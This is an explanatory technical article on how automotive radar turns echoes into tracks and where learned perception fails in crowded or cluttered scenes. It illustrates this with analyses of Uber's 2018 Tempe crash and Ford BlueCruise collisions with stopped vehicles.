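# Assuring learned tracking and perception in automotive radar when scenes are crowded or cluttered

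## How a car radar turns echoes into tracks, and what can go wrong in a busy scene

Automotive radar sends out radio waves from a car and uses their echoes to measure where surrounding objects are and how fast they approach or recede. Carmakers use it for adaptive cruise control (which holds a set distance to the vehicle ahead), automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. Some driverless cars use it alongside cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Darkness, rain and fog affect radar much less than they affect cameras, and radar measures speed directly. However, it measures direction only coarsely and picks up many echoes from things that do not matter to the driver.

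The radar usually outputs a list of tracks. A track is a running estimate of one object's position and speed, which software updates each frame, often ten or twenty times a second. The vehicle function that uses the list, such as emergency braking or cruise control, is called the host, and it normally has no access to the raw echoes. For decades engineers wrote all of this software by hand, but parts of it are now learned, meaning that their behaviour comes from fitting them to recorded data.

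A learned component can do well on average and still have a failure regime, a describable set of conditions in which it makes errors much more often. For radar, the two conditions that matter most are crowding, when many objects stand close together, and clutter, the echoes that come from road, rails, walls, rain or noise rather than from an object of interest. Anyone judging such a component needs to know how its developers looked for its failure regimes, whether it can report low confidence to the host, and what evidence should be enough. The answers depend on how the signal chain works.

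### From echo to detection

A modern car radar transmits a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW), made up of repeated chirps in which the frequency climbs steadily for some tens of microseconds. The receiver mixes the incoming echo with the wave that the radar is transmitting at that moment. The echo has a lower frequency because it left earlier, and the difference, called the beat frequency, is proportional to the object's distance. For example, an echo from an object 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond. If the chirp climbs by 1 gigahertz in 50 microseconds, the transmitted frequency rises by 6.7 megahertz in that time, so the beat frequency is 6.7 megahertz.

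Motion barely shifts the frequency within a single chirp, so the radar measures speed by comparing the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle) from one chirp to the next (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026, *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*). Many car radars work near 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A car closing at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre between chirps that are 50 microseconds apart. This movement is far too small to show up as a change in distance, but it shortens the echo's round trip by about a quarter of a wavelength, which changes the phase by about 90 degrees. The method measures only radial speed, the part of the motion along the line between radar and object.

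The radar finds an echo's direction by comparing its phase across the receiving antennas, since an echo from the side reaches one antenna slightly before the next. Each pair of a transmitting and a receiving antenna adds one measurement, called a virtual channel. The supplier Aptiv went from 16 virtual channels in its seventh radar generation to 32 in its eighth. Radars that also measure height are called 4D radars because they measure distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and radial speed.

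Fourier transforms then sort the signal into a grid of cells, one for each combination of distance, speed and, in some designs, angle. Every cell contains some power, if only from noise, so the software needs a threshold. The usual method, constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) thresholding, compares each cell with its surroundings, so that the threshold rises and falls with the local noise while the rate of false alarms stays the same. *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (2026) uses a typical layout, with a window of 9 by 9 cells around the cell under test and the inner 3 by 3 left out so that the object's own echo does not count as background. The software averages the power in the remaining 72 cells and multiplies the average by a fixed factor to get the threshold. The factor is about 15 for ordinary receiver noise and a tolerated rate of one false alarm per million cells.

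A cell whose echo is strong enough to pass the threshold becomes a detection, also called a radar point, with a range, an angle and a relative speed. Raising the threshold makes the radar miss more real objects (missed detections), and lowering it makes the radar report more objects that are not there (false alarms). The radar discards echoes below the threshold before any later software runs, and *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss as a disadvantage of using radar points as input to trained networks.

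### From detections to tracks

One car usually returns several detections, from its bumper, wheels and sides. Clustering groups detections that are close together in position and speed, so the tracker handles one candidate object instead of each point separately.

The tracker then has to combine the new measurement with what it had computed before. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates two steps. It stores an estimate x (position and speed, for example) and a matrix P that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. In the predict step it moves the estimate forward in time with a motion model F, such as constant speed, and adds some uncertainty Q because real cars accelerate and turn:

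x⁻ = F x  and  P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

In the update step it compares the measurement z with the measurement that the prediction implies, H x⁻, and corrects the estimate by a share of the difference:

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R,  W = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹,  x = x⁻ + W (z − H x⁻),  P = P⁻ − W S Wᵀ

R is the variance of the sensor noise, S is the expected variance of the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and W, the Kalman gain, is the share of that difference the filter adds to its prediction. Suppose the filter predicts a car at 40 metres with a variance of 1, and the radar measures 41 metres with a variance of 0.25. S is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the gain is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The new estimate is 40.8 metres, closer to the measurement because the measurement has the lower variance, and the variance of the estimate falls to 0.2.

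Between the two steps, the software decides which detection belongs to which track, which is called data association. The tracker draws a gate around each predicted position and ignores every detection outside it. The gate is normally an ellipse whose size depends on S. In two dimensions, a limit of 9.2 on the squared distance, measured in units of the expected spread, keeps 99% of genuine detections. If the expected spread is about 0.6 metres in each direction, the gate covers about 10 square metres. When several detections fall inside the gate, a simple tracker uses the nearest. Joint probabilistic data association, which *State Estimation* (2026) presents as a representative method, instead updates the track with all of them, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one.

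A tracker must also decide when to start and end a track. A common rule opens a tentative track when a detection matches no existing track, confirms it if detections match it in the next few frames, and deletes it after several frames without a match. Many trackers condense this history into an existence probability, an estimate of how likely the tracked object is to be real. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) computes this probability with a hand-written formula for lidar, which scores a track on its age, the share of frames in which a measurement matched it, and how steady its shape and motion have been. An engineer chose the formula's weights and limits without optimising them against data.

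### Where trained networks have entered the chain

Trained networks now exist for nearly every one of these steps, although most of the published ones are research prototypes. Before the threshold, *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to sharpen the grid of distance and speed. At the threshold, *STAR* (Song, Paek and Kong, 2026) replaces CFAR-type selection with a network that scores every cell by its usefulness for finding objects and keeps the best 8,192. Retraining six existing object detectors on these points raised average precision (a score out of 100 that takes in both missed detections and false alarms) by about 4.8 points on average. When a frame has too few useful cells, the network makes up the number with background points, which sometimes form wall-like rows at the edge of the scene. Halving the number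 of points kept lowered the score for cars, seen from above, from 74.3 to 68.5. All the vehicles in a crowded street have to share the same 8,192 points, so crowded frames are the first place to look for problems, but the published averages do not separate them from empty ones.

*CORENet* (2025) works one step later. It learns from lidar recordings which radar points to keep, but needs only radar when in use. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) deals with neighbouring objects. Its network takes a small block of the grid, about 6 metres deep and 2 metres per second wide, and estimates whether it contains zero, one or two objects, the direction of each, and how uncertain that direction is.

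Inside the tracker, KalmanNet keeps the predict and update steps but takes the gain W from a recurrent network that carries a memory from frame to frame. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), most of them at Mercedes-Benz, report that the plain version was less accurate and less stable than a rule-based filter on real car radar. Their extended version, with separate modules for radar, lidar and camera, reached a mean error in forward position of 0.27 metres on recordings from the city of Delft, against 0.74 metres for a classical filter. The classical filter had the lower error in sideways speed, at 0.34 against 0.57 metres per second. They did not tune the classical filters intensively. They also used the hand-annotated boxes around each object to form the clusters, which removed most false points and doubtful associations from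 the test. The comparison therefore shows how well the filters smooth a known object's path, but gives little evidence about how they perform in a busy scene.

In *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026), a network computes the existence probability, which controls when the tracker confirms, keeps or ends a track.

Production radars have moved the same way, with less public detail. Bosch's *Radar technology*, a press release on its SX600 and SX601 radar chips, describes a choice of conventional or neural-network processing on the same chip. Bosch says networks on the SX601 can distinguish objects including pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, guardrails and parked cars, but gives no error rates. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, describes machine-learned models that extract information from each sensor in its sixth-generation system, including the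 radar.

Some developers put a hand-written check after the network. When a trained detector proposes a car, Engert and colleagues compute the echoes that a car in that pose should produce and compare them with the measured echoes. If the two disagree, the software corrects the heading. This cut the heading error by about 19% on 1,192 frames of real radar data. Such a check is a modest form of supervisor, which is a simpler component that can be verified separately and can limit or override a learned one.

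### What crowding and clutter do to the signal

Radar separates objects well by distance but poorly by direction, so objects side by side can merge. Two echoes stay separate if their ranges differ by more than the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth of the chirp, which is 15 centimetres for a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz. Angular resolution depends on the antenna array, and the space behind a bumper limits the array's size. At a distance of 50 metres, a radar that resolves 5 degrees cannot separate two objects by angle if they are less than 4.4 metres apart, a gap wider than a lane. Two cars driving side by side at the same speed can then produce one peak. *Spatial Angular Pseudo-Derivative Search Algorithm* (2026) adds that the merged peak generally becomes more pronounced as more signals join it, so two cars may look like one stronger reflector. Newer hardware eases the problem. Mobileye,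 a supplier of driving sensors, states a resolution below half a degree for its imaging radar, or about 0.9 metres at 100 metres.

Strong echoes also mask weak ones. Aptiv's Kyle Everly says in a company *Q&A* that a driver can easily tell a pedestrian from a truck next to them, but the radar can lose the pedestrian in the truck's echo. Separating the two is hardest when they are at the same distance and moving at the same speed, because the radar can then distinguish them only by angle. Mobileye (2024) gives the example of a child at 150 metres and a bus at 10 metres. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so distance alone makes the child's echo about 50,000 times (47 decibels) weaker, even before accounting for the difference in size. Mobileye puts the dynamic range of other car radars, the span between the strongest and weakest echoes they can handle together, at 60 decibels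 and its own radar's at 100.

The threshold makes masking worse. Suppose one of the 72 reference cells holds a truck's echo at 1,000 times the noise level. The average rises from 1 to about 15, and the threshold from 15 to about 227 times the noise. A pedestrian at 100 times the noise would be detected easily alone but missed next to the truck. Many radars therefore rank the reference cells and use the one at a fixed place in the order, which a single strong echo barely changes. Zhang, Xue and Zhang (2025), in *Reliable Clutter Suppression for Slow-Moving Weak Target Radar Detection*, confirm that ranking handles masking better but needs more computation. However, in a test outside the automotive field, with a weak, slow target similar to a small drone and a strong fixed reflector at nearly the same distance, both the averaging and ranking versions missed the target in all ten scans.

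Near objects can hide far ones, as when a van blocks the radar's view of a motorcycle ahead of it. While the motorcycle is hidden, the tracker relies on prediction alone, so the covariance P grows with every frame and the gate widens with it.

Radar has trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the road because both have the same speed relative to the car. If the car is driving at 30 metres per second, a stopped lorry, a manhole cover and a sign above the lane all approach at 30 metres per second when they are straight ahead. A car ahead travelling at 25 metres per second is easier to distinguish because the gap closes at only 5. Software can remove most clutter by discarding echoes that match the road's speed, but this also discards the stopped lorry. Zhang and colleagues report that a filter against stationary echoes also suppresses slow targets. A pedestrian crossing directly in front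 of the car presents a similar problem, since walking sideways adds almost nothing to the radial speed.

CFAR limits false alarms from noise, but strong clutter still gets through because a guardrail or tunnel wall returns a real echo powerful enough to pass any sensible threshold. Walls and other vehicles can also act as mirrors and produce a ghost, a false object that appears where a reflected radar path seems to end.

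### What clutter does inside the gate

If clutter produces 0.02 false points per square metre, the gate of 10 square metres contains 0.2 false points on average. If false points occur independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which the measurement model of *PiVoT* (2026), a tracker for heavy clutter, also assumes. The chance of at least one false point in the gate is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. At ten times the clutter density, the average is 2 and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

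The same arithmetic applies to the rules for opening and closing tracks. Suppose the tracker confirms a new track when its gate contains a detection in both of the next two frames, and deletes a track after three frames with an empty gate.

| Gate and clutter density | False points per frame, on average | At least one in the gate | Stray point becomes a confirmed track | Track of a departed object closes after three frames |
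|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m², 0.02 per m² | 0.2 | 18% | 3% | 55% |
| 40 m², 0.02 per m² | 0.8 | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 10 m², 0.2 per m² | 2 | 86% | 75% | 0.2% |

In the dense scene, three out of four stray points turn into tracks, and the tracks of objects that have left almost never close. In the middle row, clutter stays the same but the position uncertainty doubles, for instance because a van has hidden the object for a while, and the gate quadruples in area. Designers can require more hits before confirming a track, but this also delays confirmation of a real pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The table assumes that stray points are independent from frame to frame, which is fair for noise but not for a guardrail, whose echoes return from nearly the same places each time, so it probably understates the number of false tracks from fixed structures.

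### What a radar can be unsure about

*Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving* (Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues, 2024) uses Dietmayer's division of perception uncertainty into existence, state and class. Existence uncertainty is about whether there is an object at all, state uncertainty is about its position, heading and motion, and class uncertainty is about what it is. Clutter mainly raises doubt about existence, and an error there can lead to phantom braking, where the car brakes automatically without a real obstacle. Merged echoes make the state estimate less accurate and can also cause the radar to miss a second road user altogether. Class is harder to determine when only two or three points come back from an object.

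A host vehicle needs all three to act with care, but the classical chain supplies them unevenly. Kulkarni and Reddy point out that ordinary detections reach the tracker with no measure of their uncertainty. The Kalman filter does compute an uncertainty, the matrix P, but P covers only the state and assumes that the association was right. Because the formula for P does not include the measurement z, the computed uncertainty is the same whether the filter has just followed a clutter point or the car.

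A filter's stated uncertainty can be wrong even without association errors. Mehrfard and colleagues measured how often the true position error fell within the range that should contain it 90% of the time, based on the filter's own covariance P. On the Delft recordings, the error fell within that range 59% of the time for their extended network, 77% for plain KalmanNet, and 33% and 45% for the two classical filters.

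Learned components add another source of doubt because they may receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike their training data, such as a tunnel for a network trained only on open roads. A change of sensor can also make a familiar street out-of-distribution, because antenna layout, threshold settings and the manufacturer's filtering all affect the density and spread of the radar points. Wu and colleagues warn that a network trained on one radar may learn that radar's processing instead of the general structure of radar data.

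Safety engineers split the resulting hazards between two disciplines. Functional safety, covered by the standard ISO 26262, protects against hazards from hardware or software faults, such as a broken receiver or a program that crashes. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covered by ISO 21448, protects against hazards from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a fault-free radar that merges a pedestrian with a parked truck.

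## Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe: a tracker that lost its history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) with one human operator behind the wheel. The road was dry and the street lights were on. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

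The car fused data from one lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras, and all three kinds of sensor contributed to detecting and classifying objects. When the sensors overlapped, the software gave some tracking methods priority over others and considered how recent each observation was, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation.

### The last 5.6 seconds

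The radar detected the pedestrian first, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead of the car and had walked about 3 metres out from the central median. It estimated her speed and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and from then on the log lists the lidar as the source of every classification.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
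|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
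| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency for the first time. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

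### How a change of class erased the path

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its class and its past positions, called the tracking history. The class supplied a likely goal. For example, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the positions it had recorded under the old class. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path.

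These rules explain the table. Each time the software gave the pedestrian a new class, it lost her history and treated her as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software had a short history again but assumed that she would follow the lane. At 2.5 seconds, for instance, the history under "bicycle" covered only 0.1 seconds, in which she had walked less than 20 centimetres. Neither the stationary prediction nor the lane-following one put her in front of the car.

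The software lost the object's history when detection passed from radar to lidar, just as it did when the object's class changed. The radar had already estimated a speed, but the software treated the lidar's first detection as a new object with no known velocity.

The lane widths suggest that the pedestrian was walking at about 1.8 metres per second when she entered the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact. At that pace she would have reached the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, and the log shows her partly in it after 2.4 seconds. A constant-speed motion model, like the one in a Kalman filter's predict step, could therefore have predicted the conflict if the tracker had kept her past positions.

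Uber's software also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a pedestrian would cross, it had to rely on the person's observed movement. It could do this only if it classified the person continuously as a pedestrian, because a change of class would erase the movement history.

### The one-second braking delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the jerk limit). In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, during which it could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the second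 began.

After the delay, the car would brake up to its limits if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert came when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

The delay removed a last chance to reduce the harm, but based on rough arithmetic from the logged speeds, the lost history seems to have mattered more. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 miles per hour. With the jerk limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour. To stop within the braking and jerk limits, the car needed about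 42 metres, or a little over two seconds of warning, and it was 74 metres away when she entered the left lane.

The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining the suppression with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because the combination left the operator as the main protection.

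### A sign of low confidence that nobody used

The system tracked an object until the crash, so there was little doubt that something was there. The uncertainty was about the object's class, and the software turned it into an error about motion. The class changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds, which was clear evidence of low confidence. However, the system that the NTSB describes had no way to pass this instability to the motion planner, which was the host in this car, and no rule that made the planner slow down because of it. The class "other" came closest to expressing uncertainty, but the planner treated an object in that class as stationary.

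The car's fault monitoring could not catch the problem because the system recorded no sensor or system failure on the trip. The problem therefore fell under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), not functional safety.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an analysis of trade-offs between speed and accuracy in automated vehicles, argues that the car could probably have slowed down safely while its sensors disagreed, since there were no other cars on the road. It puts the period of indecision at over six seconds, slightly longer than the 5.6 seconds in the log. This is convincing for an empty road at night, but a car that slows for every doubtful object would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. A usable rule therefore needs a threshold for how much instability should make the car slow down.

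Tempe has prompted attempts to write such rules. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the crash to motivate a requirement that software can check. A new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. A looser version asks for the right class in at least four of every five frames. Checking for changes of class needs no hand-labelled truth, so developers can run that check on any recording. Applied to the Tempe log, the strict rule would have flagged a violation no later than 4.2 seconds before impact, three seconds before the software recognised an emergency. The published tool works offline, so its direct use would be to find such cases in recordings of test drives.

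*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) proposes running similar checks while a system operates, including one for objects that flicker in and out of consecutive video frames. A failed check can trigger a corrective action, such as switching off an autopilot. These checks can catch errors that a network makes with high confidence, which a monitor based only on the network's uncertainty estimates would miss. In the Tempe crash, each classification could have had a high score even though the sequence as a whole made no sense.

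### Radar, classifier, tracker and operator

The NTSB did not quantify how much each technical fault contributed to the crash, but its timeline allows a rough ranking. The radar contributed little, because it detected the pedestrian before any other sensor and early enough for the car to stop. Its first classification of her was wrong and, like any radar, it could provide little information about her sideways movement, but neither problem made the crash unavoidable.

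The classifier contributed more to the crash, because it never identified the pedestrian correctly and kept switching between wrong classes. Even so, developers should expect classification errors, particularly for a person walking beside a bicycle at night. The largest technical contribution came from the design of the tracker and path prediction, which discarded reliable past positions when the uncertain classification changed. Better training of the classifier would have made this problem rarer, but would not have removed the rule that caused it. The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not describe the classifier's internal workings.

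The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to notice. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode and, on the final trip, looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB called this automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. The operator was therefore least reliable at catching the software's rare failures.

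Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking logic but not how well the sensors would have detected her. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, is stronger evidence. A standard XC90 either avoided a crash dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

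### What had counted as enough evidence, and what changed

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. The company therefore knew about the triggering condition but had not turned it into a software requirement. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an earlier study, which found that the organisation was under pressure to deliver a working system and learned slowly from its test data because there was too much of it. Arizona did not require an application or a safety plan for tests with a person in the car. In 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable.

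Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had made several technical changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
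- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency.

Uber also put a second person back in the car, added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this single test itself, on a scene it already knew. Several parts of the software had changed at once, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 miles per hour, where there is more time to check a hazard.

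The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, an organisation-wide process for setting safety policy, managing risks, checking that the controls work, and training staff. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit applications explaining how they will handle crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review those applications. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to make developers' voluntary safety reports mandatory and to evaluate them.

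NHTSA (2020) declined, saying that developers had no consensus on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. As of April 2026, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed both requests to NHTSA as open with an unacceptable response, and the requests to Arizona as still awaiting a response. The recommendation to Uber closed in April 2024, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. By then, another developer had acquired the Uber unit.

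### What carries over to a crowded scene

The Tempe scene was uncrowded, with one pedestrian, a clear line of sight and no notable clutter in the log. But it showed how an uncertain output, the object's class, can destroy a more reliable one, its tracking history, and crowding can make this happen more often. When echoes from neighbouring objects merge and separate again, their apparent size and shape change, and the class is likely to change too. Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames per second and each frame has an independent 2% chance of changing an object's class. About 82% of objects then have an unbroken history over the last second. If crowding raises the chance to 20%, only 11% do.

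A tracker can also lose history without any change of class, when it deletes a track and opens a new one for the same object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows how to quantify this risk in a safety case. In its example, a car approaches a stopped car, the tracker loses the object after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Developers can then test whether runs of that length occur. For Uber's software, the equivalent figure would have been one, because a single change of class was enough to remove the history.

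Uber's repair is also less straightforward in a crowd. With one pedestrian, the earlier positions almost certainly belong to the same person. With many people close together, data association can attach one person's detections to another's track, and a tracker that keeps all past positions will then predict a path from a mixture of the two. Slowing down whenever an object's class flickers can also cause needless braking, because in a dense street some object is likely to be flickering most of the time. Ford's rule for stationary objects at highway speed, like Uber's delay, is meant to avoid needless braking. A planner can balance these risks better if the tracker reports how uncertain each object's class, motion and association are, as the confidence fields in some sensor interfaces are meant to do.

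## Ford BlueCruise: ignoring stopped vehicles at speed to avoid false alarms

BlueCruise is a Ford driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes on mapped motorways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. It combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which detects vehicles ahead with radar and a camera. Above a set speed, the cruise control does not slow down for stationary objects. This goes further than Uber's software, which suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm.

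NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened investigation EA25001, reports that the cruise control ignores stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above because of possible false detections at long distances. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) puts the threshold at speeds above 65 mph and explains that Ford counts an object as stationary only if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving. The cruise control can therefore still brake behind a car that slows to a halt in front of it, but it ignores one that was already stopped when the sensors first detected it.

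### Two night crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise engaged hit a Honda CR-V at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda was stopped in the centre lane, and its driver died. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered in either crash.

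Little is known about what the sensors detected in San Antonio, because the BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash. The Philadelphia module saved two seconds of data. The first object in its log is a moving car 71 metres ahead and to the right, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Elantra was 64 metres away at that moment, but it appears in the log only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. The camera had reported no threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar detected the Elantra.

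The combined radar and camera system had low confidence that the Elantra was a threat. It did not request emergency braking, but it requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. By then, confidence hardly mattered, because full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed by only about 7 mph. The late detection is harder to explain. The module records only the vehicle that the software has selected as the lead, so the radar may have detected the Elantra earlier and tracked it among other objects.

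### Why a stopped car resembles a bridge

Radar can barely separate a stopped car from a bridge by relative speed, since neither is moving. The bridge approaches slightly more slowly because it is above the line of travel, which multiplies its relative speed by the cosine of the angle. At 62 mph, a bridge 2 degrees above the line of travel approaches 1.7 centimetres per second more slowly than a stopped car directly ahead. That difference is too small for a radar that observes for 20 milliseconds per frame, which can resolve differences of about 10 centimetres per second.

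That leaves direction as the way to tell a bridge from a stopped car. Suppose the underside of the bridge is 5 metres above the road and the radar is mounted at half a metre. The table shows how far ahead the cruise control must start braking to stop with a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and the vertical angle between the bridge and a car at that distance.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Angle between car and bridge |
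|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 30 m | 8.5° |
| 45 mph | 67 m | 3.8° |
| 62 mph | 128 m | 2.0° |
| 75 mph | 187 m | 1.4° |

A radar that does not measure height cannot use this angle, and one that resolves 5 degrees vertically can use it comfortably only at the lowest speed. Radars can often locate a single clean echo more precisely than their resolution, but the bridge's echo also reflects off the road, and the two echoes can merge. A steel plate in the road is even harder to distinguish by angle, because from 128 metres it lies only 0.2 degrees below the radar's horizontal.

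On a bend, a roadside sign can be straight ahead of the car. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane curves about 8 metres to the side over a distance of 128 metres. The tracker therefore needs the shape of the road to determine that the sign is not in the lane.

A camera can distinguish a car from a bridge by appearance, but NHTSA notes that poor illumination may limit the system. So at night and at high speed, both the camera and the radar are weak.

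Emergency braking has an easier task because it brakes much harder and so can wait longer. The NTSB calculates that a car at 62 mph needs about 45 metres to stop when braking at 1 g. At that distance the bridge is almost 6 degrees above the car. This may be why Ford put no speed limit on emergency braking for vehicles, although the braking does require high confidence from the combined sensors. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems' confidence to reach that level in conditions like those of the two crashes.

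### One threshold, two errors

Such a system scores how strongly the evidence suggests a real vehicle in the lane, and the car responds when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that the scores of harmless structures and of stopped cars each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The farther apart the two averages are, in standard deviations, the better the sensors can tell stopped cars from harmless structures.

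| Structures that cause a false alarm | Stopped cars missed, averages 2 apart | Stopped cars missed, averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 39% |

Raising the threshold moves the system down the table, which means fewer false alarms but more missed stopped vehicles. A driver who passes two structures a minute would get more than one needless slowdown an hour in the top row, and about one every eight hours in the middle row. Only better evidence, such as finer angular resolution or a second sensor that works at night, reduces both errors at once.

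The rarity of stopped cars makes the problem worse. The better system in the middle row detects 82% of stopped cars, but if there is one stopped car for every 10,000 structures, it produces about 12 needless slowdowns for each justified one. Ford's concern about false alarms is reasonable on these numbers.

Above 62 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not brake for stationary objects that its sensors have not detected moving. It therefore never brakes for signs or bridges, but it also misses every stopped car that meets this condition. The rule is easy to check because it depends on speed and movement history, not on the quality of a classifier.

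A designer can set separate thresholds for separate responses, because a false chime does less harm than false braking. Ford does this to some extent. In Philadelphia, the evidence was enough to request a warning but not emergency braking. However, according to the owner's manual and Ford's explanations to investigators, the system does no gentle early braking for a stopped car above the rule's cutoff speed, and the emergency functions have to recognise the car late and with high confidence.

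### What false braking costs

NHTSA has also investigated the opposite error. In February 2022 it opened a probe of Tesla cars that slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. On 2 July 2026 the agency announced that it had closed the probe, which by then covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022.

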